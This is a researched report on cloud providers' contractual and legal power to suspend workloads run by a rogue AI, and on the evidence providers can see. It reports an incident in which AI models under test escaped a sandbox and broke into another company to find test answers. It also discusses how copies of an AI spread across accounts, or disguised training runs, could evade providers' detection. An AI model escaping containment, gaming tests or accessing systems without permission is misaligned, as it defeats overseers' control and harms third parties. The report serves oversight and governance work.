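# Can cloud providers shut down a rogue AI? Their contractual power to suspend suspected malicious workloads

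## What is a compute provider, and what can it switch off?

A compute provider is a company that rents computing power to others over the internet. Its customers include banks, shops, universities, hobbyists and many of the firms that build artificial intelligence. Advanced AI models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. These centres cost so much that AI developers often rent space in someone else's, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Because providers own the machines, they can turn them off, and they do so when a customer's machines send spam or attack other computers. They act under their terms of service, without going to court and often without learning who was responsible.

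Providers might be able to use the same power against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against or outside the instructions and control of the people responsible for it. A system can go rogue without malice. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for others, to look for the answers to the test (Bailey, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, 2026). Whether a provider could stop such a system depends first on what the provider can switch off and what would keep running afterwards.

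### What a customer rents

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and give back quickly over a network. A customer can start a hundred machines without help from the provider's staff, and so can a program with the right credentials. A workload is the set of programs a customer runs on rented machines, along with their data and network traffic. A customer with a workload on a provider's machines is called a tenant. Because the pool is shared, many tenants have workloads on the same hardware at once.

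Customers need an account to use a cloud provider. In its customer agreement of June 2026, AWS (Amazon Web Services, the largest provider) asks for a valid email address and form of payment. It holds the customer responsible for all activity under the account, including activity the customer never authorised.

A customer with an account can start a virtual machine. Software divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, sells virtual machines as "Droplets". DigitalOcean's *How to Recover Access to Droplets using the Recovery Console* describes each one as a new server that works alone or as part of something larger. A container, which is lighter than a virtual machine, packages a program with the files it needs and shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. A sandbox is a closed-off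 environment, often a virtual machine or a container, for running code that people do not fully trust. Developers use sandboxes to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Data is stored on virtual disks or in a separate storage service, and it usually outlasts the machine that wrote it. Each machine that faces the internet has a network address, a number that other computers use to reach it. Traffic to that address passes through numbered channels called ports. An outsider under attack may know only the attacker's address. An access key is a long secret string that a program presents to the provider in place of a password. Anyone who holds the key can order the provider's systems to do things like start a machine, read a file or make another key.

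Mell and Grance describe three kinds of cloud service, which give the customer different amounts of control. With infrastructure as a service, the customer picks the operating system and can run any software, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. With platform as a service, the customer controls only its own application. With software as a service, the customer only uses the provider's application, such as web email. An AI model copied onto a rented machine would be an infrastructure workload, and to the provider it is one more program that a customer chose to run.

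### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and everyone else

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies. According to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), AWS had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter. Together, these three companies could therefore cut off customers who account for about three fifths of the spending. Many other firms share the rest of the market.

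Some of those firms are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI work. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* contrasts this narrow focus with a hyperscaler's broad catalogue. Neoclouds are still small compared with the largest providers, and CoreWeave, the leading one, held 2% of the whole cloud market in Haranas's figures. But they are growing very fast, and Synergy's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their revenue at $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, more than three times that of a year earlier.

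Then come smaller hosts such as DigitalOcean, and below them platforms and resellers that sell access to machines belonging to another provider.

These categories overlap, because a hyperscaler can also be another provider's customer. Microsoft rents out its own machines, but it is also one of CoreWeave's top customers, along with OpenAI, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. AI developers are becoming providers too. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that runs its models on its own hardware has no outside provider that can cut it off. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not escape oversight by labelling its computing as internal.

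### Tenants of tenants

Suppose a student pastes a program into a website that runs code for its users, and the website rents its machines from AWS. The program starts attacking a bank. The bank's engineers see that the attack comes from an AWS network address and complain to AWS. AWS staff look up the account behind the address and find the website. The website is AWS's customer, so AWS has no contract with the student and may never have heard of them.

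This arrangement, called nested tenancy, is common, which makes it harder for a provider to tell which virtual machine sent suspicious traffic. Broadcom, which owns VMware, sells a service that runs VMware's software on AWS machines. Broadcom's *"Your Amazon EC2 Abuse Report" Email from VMware support* explains that a warning from AWS may look odd to customers because it lists VMware's account number and the VMware host through which the traffic left, not the customer's own virtual machine. If AWS switched off the host, every virtual machine on it would go down, including those not involved in the suspected abuse.

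A cloud company can deal with this by having the platforms it hosts police their own users. AWS's agreement requires a customer that learns of a violation by one of its users to suspend that user immediately. Google Cloud tells businesses that host other people's content to publish rules, accept abuse reports and act on alerts promptly. The platform can single out one user, which the cloud company often cannot do. If the platform doesn't notice the abuse or won't act on it, the cloud company has to cut off all or part of the platform instead.

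The last user in the chain may also have no account. During the July 2026 incident, the agent used sandboxes on Modal, a platform for running code, through an entry point that one of Modal's customers had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this in a statement to Reuters, quoted in Willison (2026).

### From a rate limit to deletion

The mildest measure is to limit how much a customer can use, such as the number of machines or the number of requests per minute. A rate limit slows a harmful workload but does not stop it. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could reduce the computing power available to a suspicious workload while investigating it. Other limits apply to all customers, whether or not they are suspected of anything. In January 2020 AWS announced that it would restrict port 25, which is used to send email, by default. At about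 that time, more than half the entries on one blocklist kept by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus were addresses on two AWS networks. The restriction forces email through dedicated mail servers and does not affect other traffic.

A provider can also block a machine's traffic. DigitalOcean's *My Droplet is sending an outgoing flood or DDoS* says the company disables normal internet access when a customer's machine sends out the kind of flood that knocks other sites offline, though the owner can still get in through a recovery console. AWS has used a partial block. In a forum post, *SSH and EC2 Instance Connect timing out after abuse case resolved*, a customer quotes a notice in which AWS reports blocking every port except 22 and 3389, the usual ports for remote login. A full block protects outsiders from the machine, but its programs keep running and its disk stays intact. An AI agent that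 depends on a model running elsewhere would lose contact with that model, while a model on the blocked machine itself would keep running in isolation. Any other machines the customer has keep their connections.

Restricting a key, by contrast, limits what someone can do with it but doesn't stop machines that are already running. When AWS finds a customer's key in public, for instance in published code, it automatically applies a list of restrictions, last edited in March 2026. The key can no longer be used to start machines, create users, make further keys, read stored files or call the AI models that AWS offers through its Bedrock service. The list does not forbid stopping a machine. AWS says it doesn't disable the key entirely because that could disrupt the customer's production workloads. Any machines a thief started before the restriction keep running. They would keep running even if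 the key were revoked, as would anything that uses a different key.

Stopping a machine ends every program on it and clears its working memory. The disk survives, so an investigator can examine it or the owner can start the machine again. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* advises customers to stop the machine themselves or isolate it from the network. Microsoft can do something similar to everything under a subscription, the unit in which its customers rent. Its *Azure subscription states* describes a "disabled" state, mostly for customers who have run out of credit or not paid, in which virtual machines stop, temporary network addresses are released for reuse and storage becomes read-only. Permanent deletion follows after 1 to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. Stopping a single machine leaves the account working, so the account holder, or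 a program with a valid key, can start a replacement.

Suspension closes that gap by taking away the customer's access as well as the machines, though a good deal turns on what exactly the provider suspends. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* set out four levels:

| What Google suspends | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A project (a group of related machines and data) | All workloads in the project | The customer's other projects |
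| A user's Google Cloud account | The user's access to cloud projects | Gmail and other Google services |
| A billing account | Everything that the billing account pays for | Projects on other billing accounts |
| A whole Google account | The person's access to every Google service | Projects that have another active owner |

As the last row shows, even if Google shuts a person out of all its services, a project with a second owner keeps running. To be sure of stopping the machines, Google has to suspend the project or the billing account. But when a company that resells Google's cloud suspends one of its own customers, Google Cloud only prevents that customer from creating new virtual machines and lets the existing ones run.

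Termination ends the contract, and deletion of the data follows, though the two need not happen together. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, although some stored files are deleted much sooner. AWS normally leaves a departing customer's data in place for 30 days, but doesn't promise to do so when it ends the contract for cause. Deletion is the only one of these measures that a provider cannot undo, and it destroys evidence along with the workload, which is a good reason to suspend first. It also affects only the provider's own systems, so a copy of the same program at another company would remain.

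### Conduct and identity

A provider can take any of these steps without establishing who or what is responsible for the activity. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* define abuse as any use of its services that violates its terms, and the examples include intrusion attempts, spam and phishing. These are all things a workload does, whoever is behind it. Google likewise sends alerts about malware, phishing and cryptocurrency mining. Google Cloud's appeal form for suspended customers later asks whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had compromised the project. Google notes that cryptocurrency mining usually follows a break-in, and DigitalOcean assumes the same about machines that send floods of traffic.

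The provider also does not need to read a customer's files to shut down an account. In an older statement about password-guessing attacks from its machines, AWS said that it does not inspect the contents of customers' machines, and that it had shut down the account responsible after confirming the abuse.

A provider has the advantage that it can stop a rogue AI without first identifying it as one. Suppose a rented machine begins trying passwords on thousands of strangers' servers. The culprit could be the customer, a thief with the customer's key, an AI agent that the customer had set to some harmless task, or an AI that nobody controls any longer. Finding out which might take a long investigation, and a court would want to know the answer. The provider can stop the machine in the meantime because the conduct breaks the same rule in every case.

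After switching off a machine, a provider has to decide whether to restore the account. If it doesn't know who the customer was, it will have trouble recognising them when they return with a new email address and another card. An AI poses a further problem because copies of it may be running on several accounts. A provider that catches it misbehaving on one account can close that account, but may have no way of telling that another customer in the same building is running a second copy, so long as that copy does nothing to draw a complaint. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and already widespread, but judge that providers could not cut off a particular model without looking at customers' code or data, though further technical work might change that.

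## What do the contracts and the law allow?

When a compute provider cuts off a customer, it uses a right that the customer granted by accepting the terms of service. The law matters mainly if the customer later objects. The AWS Customer Agreement of June 2026 is worth reading closely because it governs ordinary customers of the largest provider and its competitors' terms are similar.

### When AWS may suspend

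Under clause 4.1, AWS may suspend a customer, or any of the customer's own users, "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably" determines that certain conditions hold. Unpaid bills and bankruptcy are among them, and so is a material breach of the agreement, meaning one that goes beyond a technicality. The conditions that bear most on a rogue AI concern how someone is using the service. AWS can act on a use that:

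- poses a security risk to its services or to any third party
- could harm its systems or another customer's
- could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability
- could be fraudulent

None of these conditions depends on who is behind the use. If a program on a rented machine is breaking into a bank, AWS can suspend access because the program puts a third party, the bank, at risk. AWS does not have to shut down the whole account, since the clause covers "any portion or all" of the services.

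The program would probably also put the customer in material breach. The AWS Acceptable Use Policy (2021) forbids customers from undermining the security of any computer or network, or letting others do so. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so it is no defence that an AI agent broke into a system against the customer's instructions.

AWS may give notice of a suspension by email, and the email counts as received when AWS sends it, even if it never arrives. AWS could therefore send the message and stop the machines in the same minute. A customer must send formal notice to AWS by fax, courier, post or personal delivery, and a registered letter takes effect after three business days. During the suspension, the customer still owes whatever fees AWS chooses to bill.

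### "Could" and "reasonably determine"

The wording of clause 4.1 changes who has to prove what. If AWS had to ask a court to stop the customer, in an ordinary civil case it would have to show that the abuse was more likely than not. Under the agreement, AWS acts first, and a customer who objects has to bring a claim and show that AWS broke the contract. Even if the workload was harmless, the customer has to show that AWS had no reasonable grounds for thinking otherwise, given what it knew at the time.

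The word "could" lowers the standard further. Suppose a rented machine starts probing thousands of other customers' machines for weaknesses, and AWS knows from experience that 30% of such cases are attacks and the rest are harmless surveys by security researchers (these numbers are invented). A court that asked whether an attack was more likely than not would find for the customer. But a use with a 30% chance of being an attack could harm other customers, so AWS would be within its rights to suspend the workload even if it believed the workload was probably harmless.

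The clause must require more than a bare possibility of harm, since almost any program could harm somebody and the word "reasonably" would otherwise add nothing. An arbitrator would presumably want evidence that pointed to this particular workload, such as an abuse report or an odd pattern of traffic. The agreement doesn't set a numerical threshold.

Still, the word "reasonably" gives customers some protection that they have not always had. In its terms for US federal agencies, AWS (2012) could suspend an account simply "if we determine" that the customer was in breach. A customer would have struggled to challenge any decision that AWS had made honestly. AWS could also remove "reasonably" from the current agreement, which it may change at any time by posting a new version on its website.

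### Removing content and ending the contract

AWS has a slower procedure for content that customers store. In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) agrees to notify a customer if it reasonably believes their content is illegal, infringes someone's rights or breaks an important term. If the customer doesn't remove the content within two business days, AWS may remove it, or suspend the service if it can't remove only that content. AWS can skip the wait when the content is illegal or may disrupt its services, or when a law, government order or government request calls for removal.

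A rogue AI's files might count as content, and the Service Terms prevail where they conflict with the customer agreement. A customer could therefore argue that AWS had to give it two business days before stopping anything, which would be far too long if the program was copying itself elsewhere. This argument is weak because clause 4.1 concerns what someone does with the service, and AWS can follow both procedures, for example by stopping a machine that is attacking a bank and dealing with the stored files later.

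Termination usually takes longer than suspension. AWS can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it doesn't have to allege any wrongdoing. Either side can terminate for a material breach that the other has not fixed within 30 days. AWS can terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend and the problem can't be fixed, or if the customer has not fixed the problem 30 days into a suspension. It can also terminate immediately if it loses a technology partner it relies on, or to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

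AWS therefore has its widest power to act at once over suspension, the step that it can reverse.

### What a wrongly suspended customer can recover

If AWS suspends a customer reasonably but mistakenly, it has not broken the contract and owes no damages. If it acts unreasonably, the customer has a claim, but clause 9 severely limits the damages. The clause excludes liability for lost profits, revenue, customers or goodwill, and for the services being unavailable. It caps liability for any other loss at what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months.

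A shop that pays AWS $2,000 a month and loses $300,000 in sales during a week's suspension can't recover those lost sales. It might claim for other costs, such as moving its site in a hurry, but only up to $24,000. Customers in the EU are somewhat better off, because neither the exclusions nor the cap limit AWS's liability there for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, though the cap still applies to ordinary negligence.

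US customers generally have to take disputes with AWS to arbitration, and they can't do so as a group. An arbitrator can award damages and order AWS to restore an account. Customers also agree to cover AWS's losses if someone else sues over their use of the service. If the bank sued AWS over the break-in, AWS could recover its losses from the customer whose machine carried it out.

Under these limits, AWS would owe little if it suspended a customer by mistake. That helps explain how a private company can risk acting on suspicion, but it also means the threat of damages gives AWS little reason to check carefully first.

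### How other providers word the same power

Under clause 4.1 of its terms, Google Cloud asks a customer who has violated its acceptable use policy to correct the problem, and may suspend if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. But clause 4.2 allows Google to suspend immediately if it suspects that an outsider has gained access to the customer's services, if it reasonably believes that it must protect its own services or other customers, or if the customer has broken any of a list of restrictions. Those restrictions include a ban on violating the acceptable use policy, so Google may immediately suspend for nearly every violation that clause 4.1 gives a customer 24 hours to correct.

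Google's contract gives it weaker grounds than AWS's for suspending a workload that attacks someone who is not a customer. Google can act on a reasonable belief to protect itself and its customers, whereas the AWS clause extends to any third party. To protect an outsider's computers, Google would have to rely on a breach by the customer running the workload, and that clause applies only if the customer "is in breach", not merely if Google reasonably believes so. If Google had misread the facts, the customer could argue that the suspension had no basis. Google might answer that it suspected a break-in, since machines that attack outsiders have often been broken into themselves.

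Google has changed these terms several times. According to its change log (Google Cloud, 2026), it revised its power to protect its services and customers in July 2023, and extended the suspension section to its office software in October 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded another change in September 2026. Google may now terminate the contract immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach cannot be fixed. Previously, the customer had 30 days to try to fix it.

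Microsoft promises the most restraint. Under its acceptable use policy, it will limit any suspension to what is reasonably necessary and give reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately. The policy bans even trying to break into someone else's system, so a failed attack is still a violation. Under a separate rule, Microsoft may limit access to its own AI services if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken the rules. That rule would not cover an AI model copied onto an ordinary virtual machine.

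Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement for Azure, last updated in March 2019, limits a suspension to the minimum necessary part of the service and only for as long as the problem lasts. These limits don't apply to free trials, which Microsoft may suspend without notice. If a paying customer hasn't fully dealt with the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and immediately delete all its data. Microsoft may also end the subscription of a customer it suspends more than twice in a year.

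CoreWeave, the leading neocloud, keeps more discretion. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to suspend a customer's reserved capacity as soon as a material violation occurs or is discovered. It must give written notice to cancel the order, but not to suspend the capacity. After cancelling, it refunds the unused part of the price, less an adjustment that recalculates past use at its on-demand rates. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets it act against any use that it "determines" (not "reasonably determines") to be covered by the policy, whether or not the policy describes that use.

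Under the *Acceptable Use Policy* of SUZKO, a smaller host, a customer caught running malware, fraud or scams loses the account the same day, without a prior suspension or a refund. SUZKO also passes on the relevant logs. Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from a much bigger network and cloud company, allows suspension or termination after one material violation or several lesser ones.

The terms differ most on appeals. Google says most customers who appeal hear back within two business days. The other companies' suspension clauses include no comparable appeal procedure.

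| Provider | Trigger | Notice | Standard of judgment | Appeal | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk to anyone; possible harm, liability or fraud; material breach | Email, effective when sent | AWS "reasonably" determines | None in the suspension clause; arbitration for US customers | Up to 12 months' fees; no lost profits |
| Google Cloud | Policy violation; danger to Google or its customers; suspected break-in | 24 hours to correct, or none | Breach, reasonable belief or suspicion, depending on the trigger | Appeal to Google | Up to 12 months' fees; no lost profits |
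| Microsoft Azure | Policy violation or other breach; need to protect customer data | Advance notice, unless Microsoft reasonably sees a need to act at once | Mostly an actual violation | None in the suspension clause | Direct losses up to 12 months' fees; no lost profits |
| CoreWeave | Material violation | None before suspension | CoreWeave "determines" what its use policy covers | None in the suspension clause | Service sold "as is"; part refund if it cancels a reservation |
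| SUZKO | Malware, fraud, scams and similar abuse | Account ends the same day | Customer "caught" in the act | None in the clause | No refund |

The largest AI workloads may run under separately signed contracts instead of a provider's public terms. OpenAI rents machines from CoreWeave under its own *Master Services Agreement*, which includes the use policy as an exhibit. Meta's contract with CoreWeave has a similar exhibit. A provider would find it harder to change a policy in a signed contract than one on its website. If a customer has a signed agreement with Google, that agreement overrides Google's public terms. The public terms are therefore a better guide to what a provider may do to an ordinary customer who signs up online than to what it may do to a leading AI developer.

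### Parler v. AWS

AWS used its powers against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Over several weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On Saturday, January 9, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. Parler went offline, and on Monday it sued in federal court in Seattle, asking for an order restoring its service while the case went on.

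The agreement then in force, like the present one, gave a party in material breach 30 days to fix the breach before the other could terminate. Parler argued that AWS had violated this rule by giving it little more than a day. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein rejected the argument on January 21 because the next provision let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. A breach by the customer gave AWS that right, and Parler had not denied being in breach, so it did not matter whether AWS had suspended the account or terminated it.

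Before ordering a company to do something while a case is pending, a US court also weighs the harm the claimant would suffer in the meantime, the hardship to each side and the public interest. Parler said its survival was at risk but conceded that money could make up for much of the damage. Rothstein saw no public interest in making AWS host violent content so soon after the riot. She also found almost no evidence for Parler's accusation that AWS had conspired with Twitter, Parler's larger rival.

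The ruling is a limited precedent for suspending a customer on suspicion. It was preliminary, and Parler soon dropped the federal case and sued in state court instead. Parler also did not deny the breach, so the judge did not need to decide whether AWS had good grounds for believing there was one. A customer with a harmless workload could dispute those grounds.

AWS has also changed the contract since then, and its right to suspend a customer no longer automatically lets it terminate the agreement immediately. A customer in Parler's position today would have a better argument against termination, but hardly a better one against suspension, which would be enough to take its site offline. Delay would be a problem even for a customer with a strong case. Parler's site was down for the ten days it waited for a ruling.

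### US immunity for good-faith blocking

Section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, gives internet companies a further defence. It protects the provider of an "interactive computer service" that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". A compute provider seems to qualify, since the definition covers services that give many users access to a server. The test also favours the provider, because it depends on what the provider itself considers objectionable.

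But Congress wrote the immunity with content in mind. A machine that guesses passwords isn't offering material to anyone, so a provider that stops it is halting an activity rather than blocking content. A malicious program might itself count as objectionable material, and *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009) gives that argument some support. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a neighbouring provision protected a security company that had blocked another firm's software as malware. However, Kaspersky had supplied a filter for people to install on their own computers. Switching off a tenant's machine is much more drastic, and it is doubtful that the immunity extends that far.

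A customer could also contest the provider's good faith, because hyperscalers rent computing power to companies they compete with. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court refused immunity to a security company accused of blocking a rival's products to hurt competition. Google or Microsoft could face a similar accusation if it suspended a competing AI developer.

Section 230 immunity would be most useful against people who have no contract with the provider. If AWS suspends a website, the website's users lose service too, and they never agreed to a cap on damages. But providers may not need the immunity, since US negligence law makes it hard for people to recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with.

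### The EU duty to give reasons

In the EU, the Digital Services Act allows a provider to suspend quickly but may require it to explain why. The Act treats cloud computing and web hosting as hosting services. Under Article 17, a host that suspends a customer's service or account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms must give a statement of reasons. It must cover the facts, the rule the host relied on, any use of automated tools and how the customer can seek redress. The host must provide it no later than the date of the restriction, so the requirement need not delay an urgent shutdown for long. Article 14 also requires providers to apply their terms objectively and proportionately.

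Like Section 230, Article 17 is an imperfect fit for compute, because it concerns information that the customer has provided. A provider that stops a machine for flooding a bank with traffic could argue that it is responding to the machine's activity, not to such information, and so does not have to send a statement of reasons. A cautious provider would send one anyway, because doing so takes little effort.

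The right to have a complaint heard is narrower. Article 20 requires an internal complaint system, and Article 21 gives users access to an outside body that settles disputes. Both apply only to online platforms, meaning services that spread their users' information to the public, and the smallest platforms are exempt. The Act's preamble excludes from this category computing and storage that only support someone else's website or app. If a compute provider suspends a social network, the network can therefore demand reasons, but not the hearing that its own users could demand if it suspended them.

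### When a government asks

The US Constitution restricts governments but mostly not private companies, so a customer normally can't claim that AWS violated its rights to free speech or due process. That can change if the government is behind the suspension. This could come up in practice because AWS may terminate a customer at a government's request, and the official making the request may have no legal power to shut the customer down.

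In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed the few situations in which constitutional limits bind a private company: when it performs a function that traditionally belonged only to governments, when the government compels it to take a particular action, or when the two act jointly. Renting out computers has never been a government monopoly, which leaves compulsion and joint action. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a private decision can also count as the government's own if the government encouraged it very strongly, but not if the government merely approved of it.

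If the FBI told a provider that a machine was attacking hospitals, and the provider looked at the traffic and suspended the machine under its own terms, the decision would remain private. It would be much harder to call the decision private if the FBI had threatened to prosecute the provider, or if the provider had agreed to switch off any machine the FBI named.

The customer may do better to sue the official in such a case. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views. Proving such pressure can be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away people who blamed the federal government for the removal of their social media posts, because they had not shown a clear enough link between the government's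 actions and the removals.

A free speech claim is unlikely to help the owner of a machine that is attacking a hospital. The constitutional limit on searches may matter more for cloud computing. A provider can usually examine its own systems for its own reasons, but if it searches a customer's files on behalf of the police, the police may need a warrant.

### A right to suspend is not a duty to suspend

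A provider with the right to suspend a customer does not have to use it. Under its *Service-Specific Terms*, Cloudflare, which protects websites and runs code for its customers, "may, but is not obligated to, limit or suspend". AWS has the same discretion because its terms use the word "may" and let it keep its rights when it does not enforce them. AWS requires its customers to immediately suspend users who break the rules, but does not promise to immediately suspend customers who do.

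The bank under attack therefore has little legal recourse against AWS. It can report the machine, but if AWS does nothing, the bank can't sue under the customer agreement, which gives outsiders no rights. Google Cloud's agreement has a similar exclusion. The bank could try suing for negligence, but US courts seldom hold a company responsible for failing to stop one stranger from harming another.

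Providers do have to obey court orders, and they can't serve customers under US sanctions. For copyright, Congress gave hosts an incentive to terminate repeat infringers. Hosts keep their protection from infringement suits only if they have a policy of doing so in appropriate circumstances, and Google's terms refer to that condition. EU law creates a broader incentive. A host that knows of illegal activity on its service can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly, though it has no general duty to look for such activity.

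US law sets no comparable condition for a rented machine that attacks other computers, though some proposed laws would create a duty to act. Without such a duty, an American provider that receives a credible report about a rogue AI on its machines can generally leave the AI running without breaking any promise to the people the AI harms.

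## What can a provider see, and how much evidence does it need?

AWS can suspend a customer once it "reasonably" determines that the customer's machines are a danger to someone, so it needs evidence linking the danger to those machines. It has plenty, because it has to record much of what customers do in order to bill them, carry out their instructions and keep its hardware running. But some of the most revealing evidence is inside the customer's machines, where AWS has promised not to look without a good reason.

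In clause 1.4 of its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Its right to suspend a customer is therefore broader than its right to inspect the customer's content. AWS can switch off a machine that is attacking a bank, but it would find it harder to justify reading the machine's disk to learn what was running the attack, since the bank's safety has little to do with maintaining AWS's services. AWS could argue that keeping attackers off its network is part of providing the service, and its case would be stronger if the machine was attacking other AWS customers. Similarly, AWS can terminate a customer just because an official asks, but it can hand over the customer's files only if legally required to.

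### From payment details to machine memory

The least intrusive evidence is the information customers provide when they open an account. Providers typically collect names, addresses, phone numbers, card or bank details, tax numbers and sometimes government identity documents, according to Heim and colleagues. They also record the network address, time zone, language and type of device from which a customer logs in. With these records, a provider might notice that one card is paying for forty accounts. But customers can fake much of this information, and AWS requires very little of it. Even a genuine identity doesn't show what a machine is doing. If a thief or an AI takes over a bakery's account, the provider's records will still describe the bakery. Billing records are harder to falsify because the provider itself counts the machines and the hours, so it can spot a bakery that suddenly rents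 200 GPUs.

An abuse report comes from outside the provider and typically gives a network address, a time and a few lines from the victim's own logs. It can be the best evidence a provider gets, because the victim knows whether it invited the traffic and the provider doesn't. Abuse reports miss any harm that the victim fails to notice or can't trace. They can also be mistaken or malicious. For example, a company could report a competitor to get it taken offline.

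A provider can also watch network traffic. To deliver a customer's data, it has to know where the data comes from and where it is going, and it can see how much there is and which ports it uses. That is enough to spot a machine trying to log in to thousands of unrelated servers. Encryption hides the contents of messages, but not the addresses, times and amounts of data. However, the provider can't tell from traffic whether anyone gave permission, so a security firm testing a client's defences at the client's request can look just like an attacker.

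Providers also log the orders that customers give to the cloud itself, such as starting a machine or making a new key. AWS shows customers their own orders through a service called CloudTrail. If an AI agent were spreading through an account, the log might show someone using an old key from an unfamiliar address, then creating new keys, then starting machines in six regions within a minute. Customers can't hide these orders from the provider with encryption, because the provider has to read an order to carry it out. But the log covers only dealings with the cloud, so it doesn't record what a program does inside a machine it already controls.

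A provider can also measure how heavily a customer's chips are used, how much power they draw and how much data passes between machines. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect such information for whole clusters of machines, and some collect it for single machines. Coarse measurements reveal little about a customer's business, but detailed ones can reveal a lot. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

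Scanning a machine's memory is the most intrusive step. The software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines can normally read all of their memory. A scan could find a known piece of malware, a stolen key or the weights of a stolen AI model, none of which the other evidence would show directly. It would also clearly involve accessing the customer's content. Google Cloud sells memory scanning as an optional security service that looks for cryptocurrency miners, among other things. Customers who turn it on have agreed to the scanning, but most rogue programs would benefit if it stayed off.

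Ordinary encryption does not prevent such a scan. It protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. With confidential computing, the processor also encrypts the memory, using keys that the provider's software cannot obtain. A hospital might want this for patient records, and an AI developer might want it to protect its weights from theft.

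| Evidence | Does ordinary encryption hide it? | Does confidential computing hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment data | No | No |
| Abuse reports | No | No |
| Network traffic | Only the contents | No more than ordinary encryption does |
| Orders to the cloud | No | No |
| Chip and power use | No | Perhaps some readings from the chip, but not its power draw |
| Memory | Not while a program is using it | Yes |

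A provider that acts on customers' conduct loses little by offering confidential computing, because it can still see attacks, orders and bills. However, it can no longer check whether a suspicious machine is running a particular AI model. Heim and colleagues hoped the same hardware might eventually let customers prove what they were running without revealing anything else. That would suit a law-abiding developer, but a rogue AI would have no reason to offer that proof.

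### Telling training from inference

Much of the research on what providers can see concerns whether they can distinguish training from inference. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well, and inference runs the finished model to get answers. Several proposals for regulating AI would restrict or monitor large training runs, so regulators would need a way to recognise them. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers could often identify such runs with data they already had.

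A provider can see from its billing records how much computing power a customer rents. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them is probably training a large model. The provider can also monitor the chips' activity. During a large training run, they work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. During inference, when a model answers users' questions, it has to communicate with those users and is busier when they are awake. Training and inference also differ in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity to spare, because the chips reached their peaks together, while inference left about 21%.

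A provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed and by the rental time. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the customer can have performed at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. If the provider's measurements show that the chips ran at 40% of their maximum, the customer performed about 10^24. A US executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many. Even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running, the total limits how large any single workload can have been. But a customer could split the work among several providers, and each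 provider's estimate would cover only its own share.

Heim and colleagues cited research that had reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart. They cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Later tests have done better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory in use, on nine GPU models. They collected data from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training samples. It performed worse against some new kinds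 of disguise, but disguising a training run usually slows it down.

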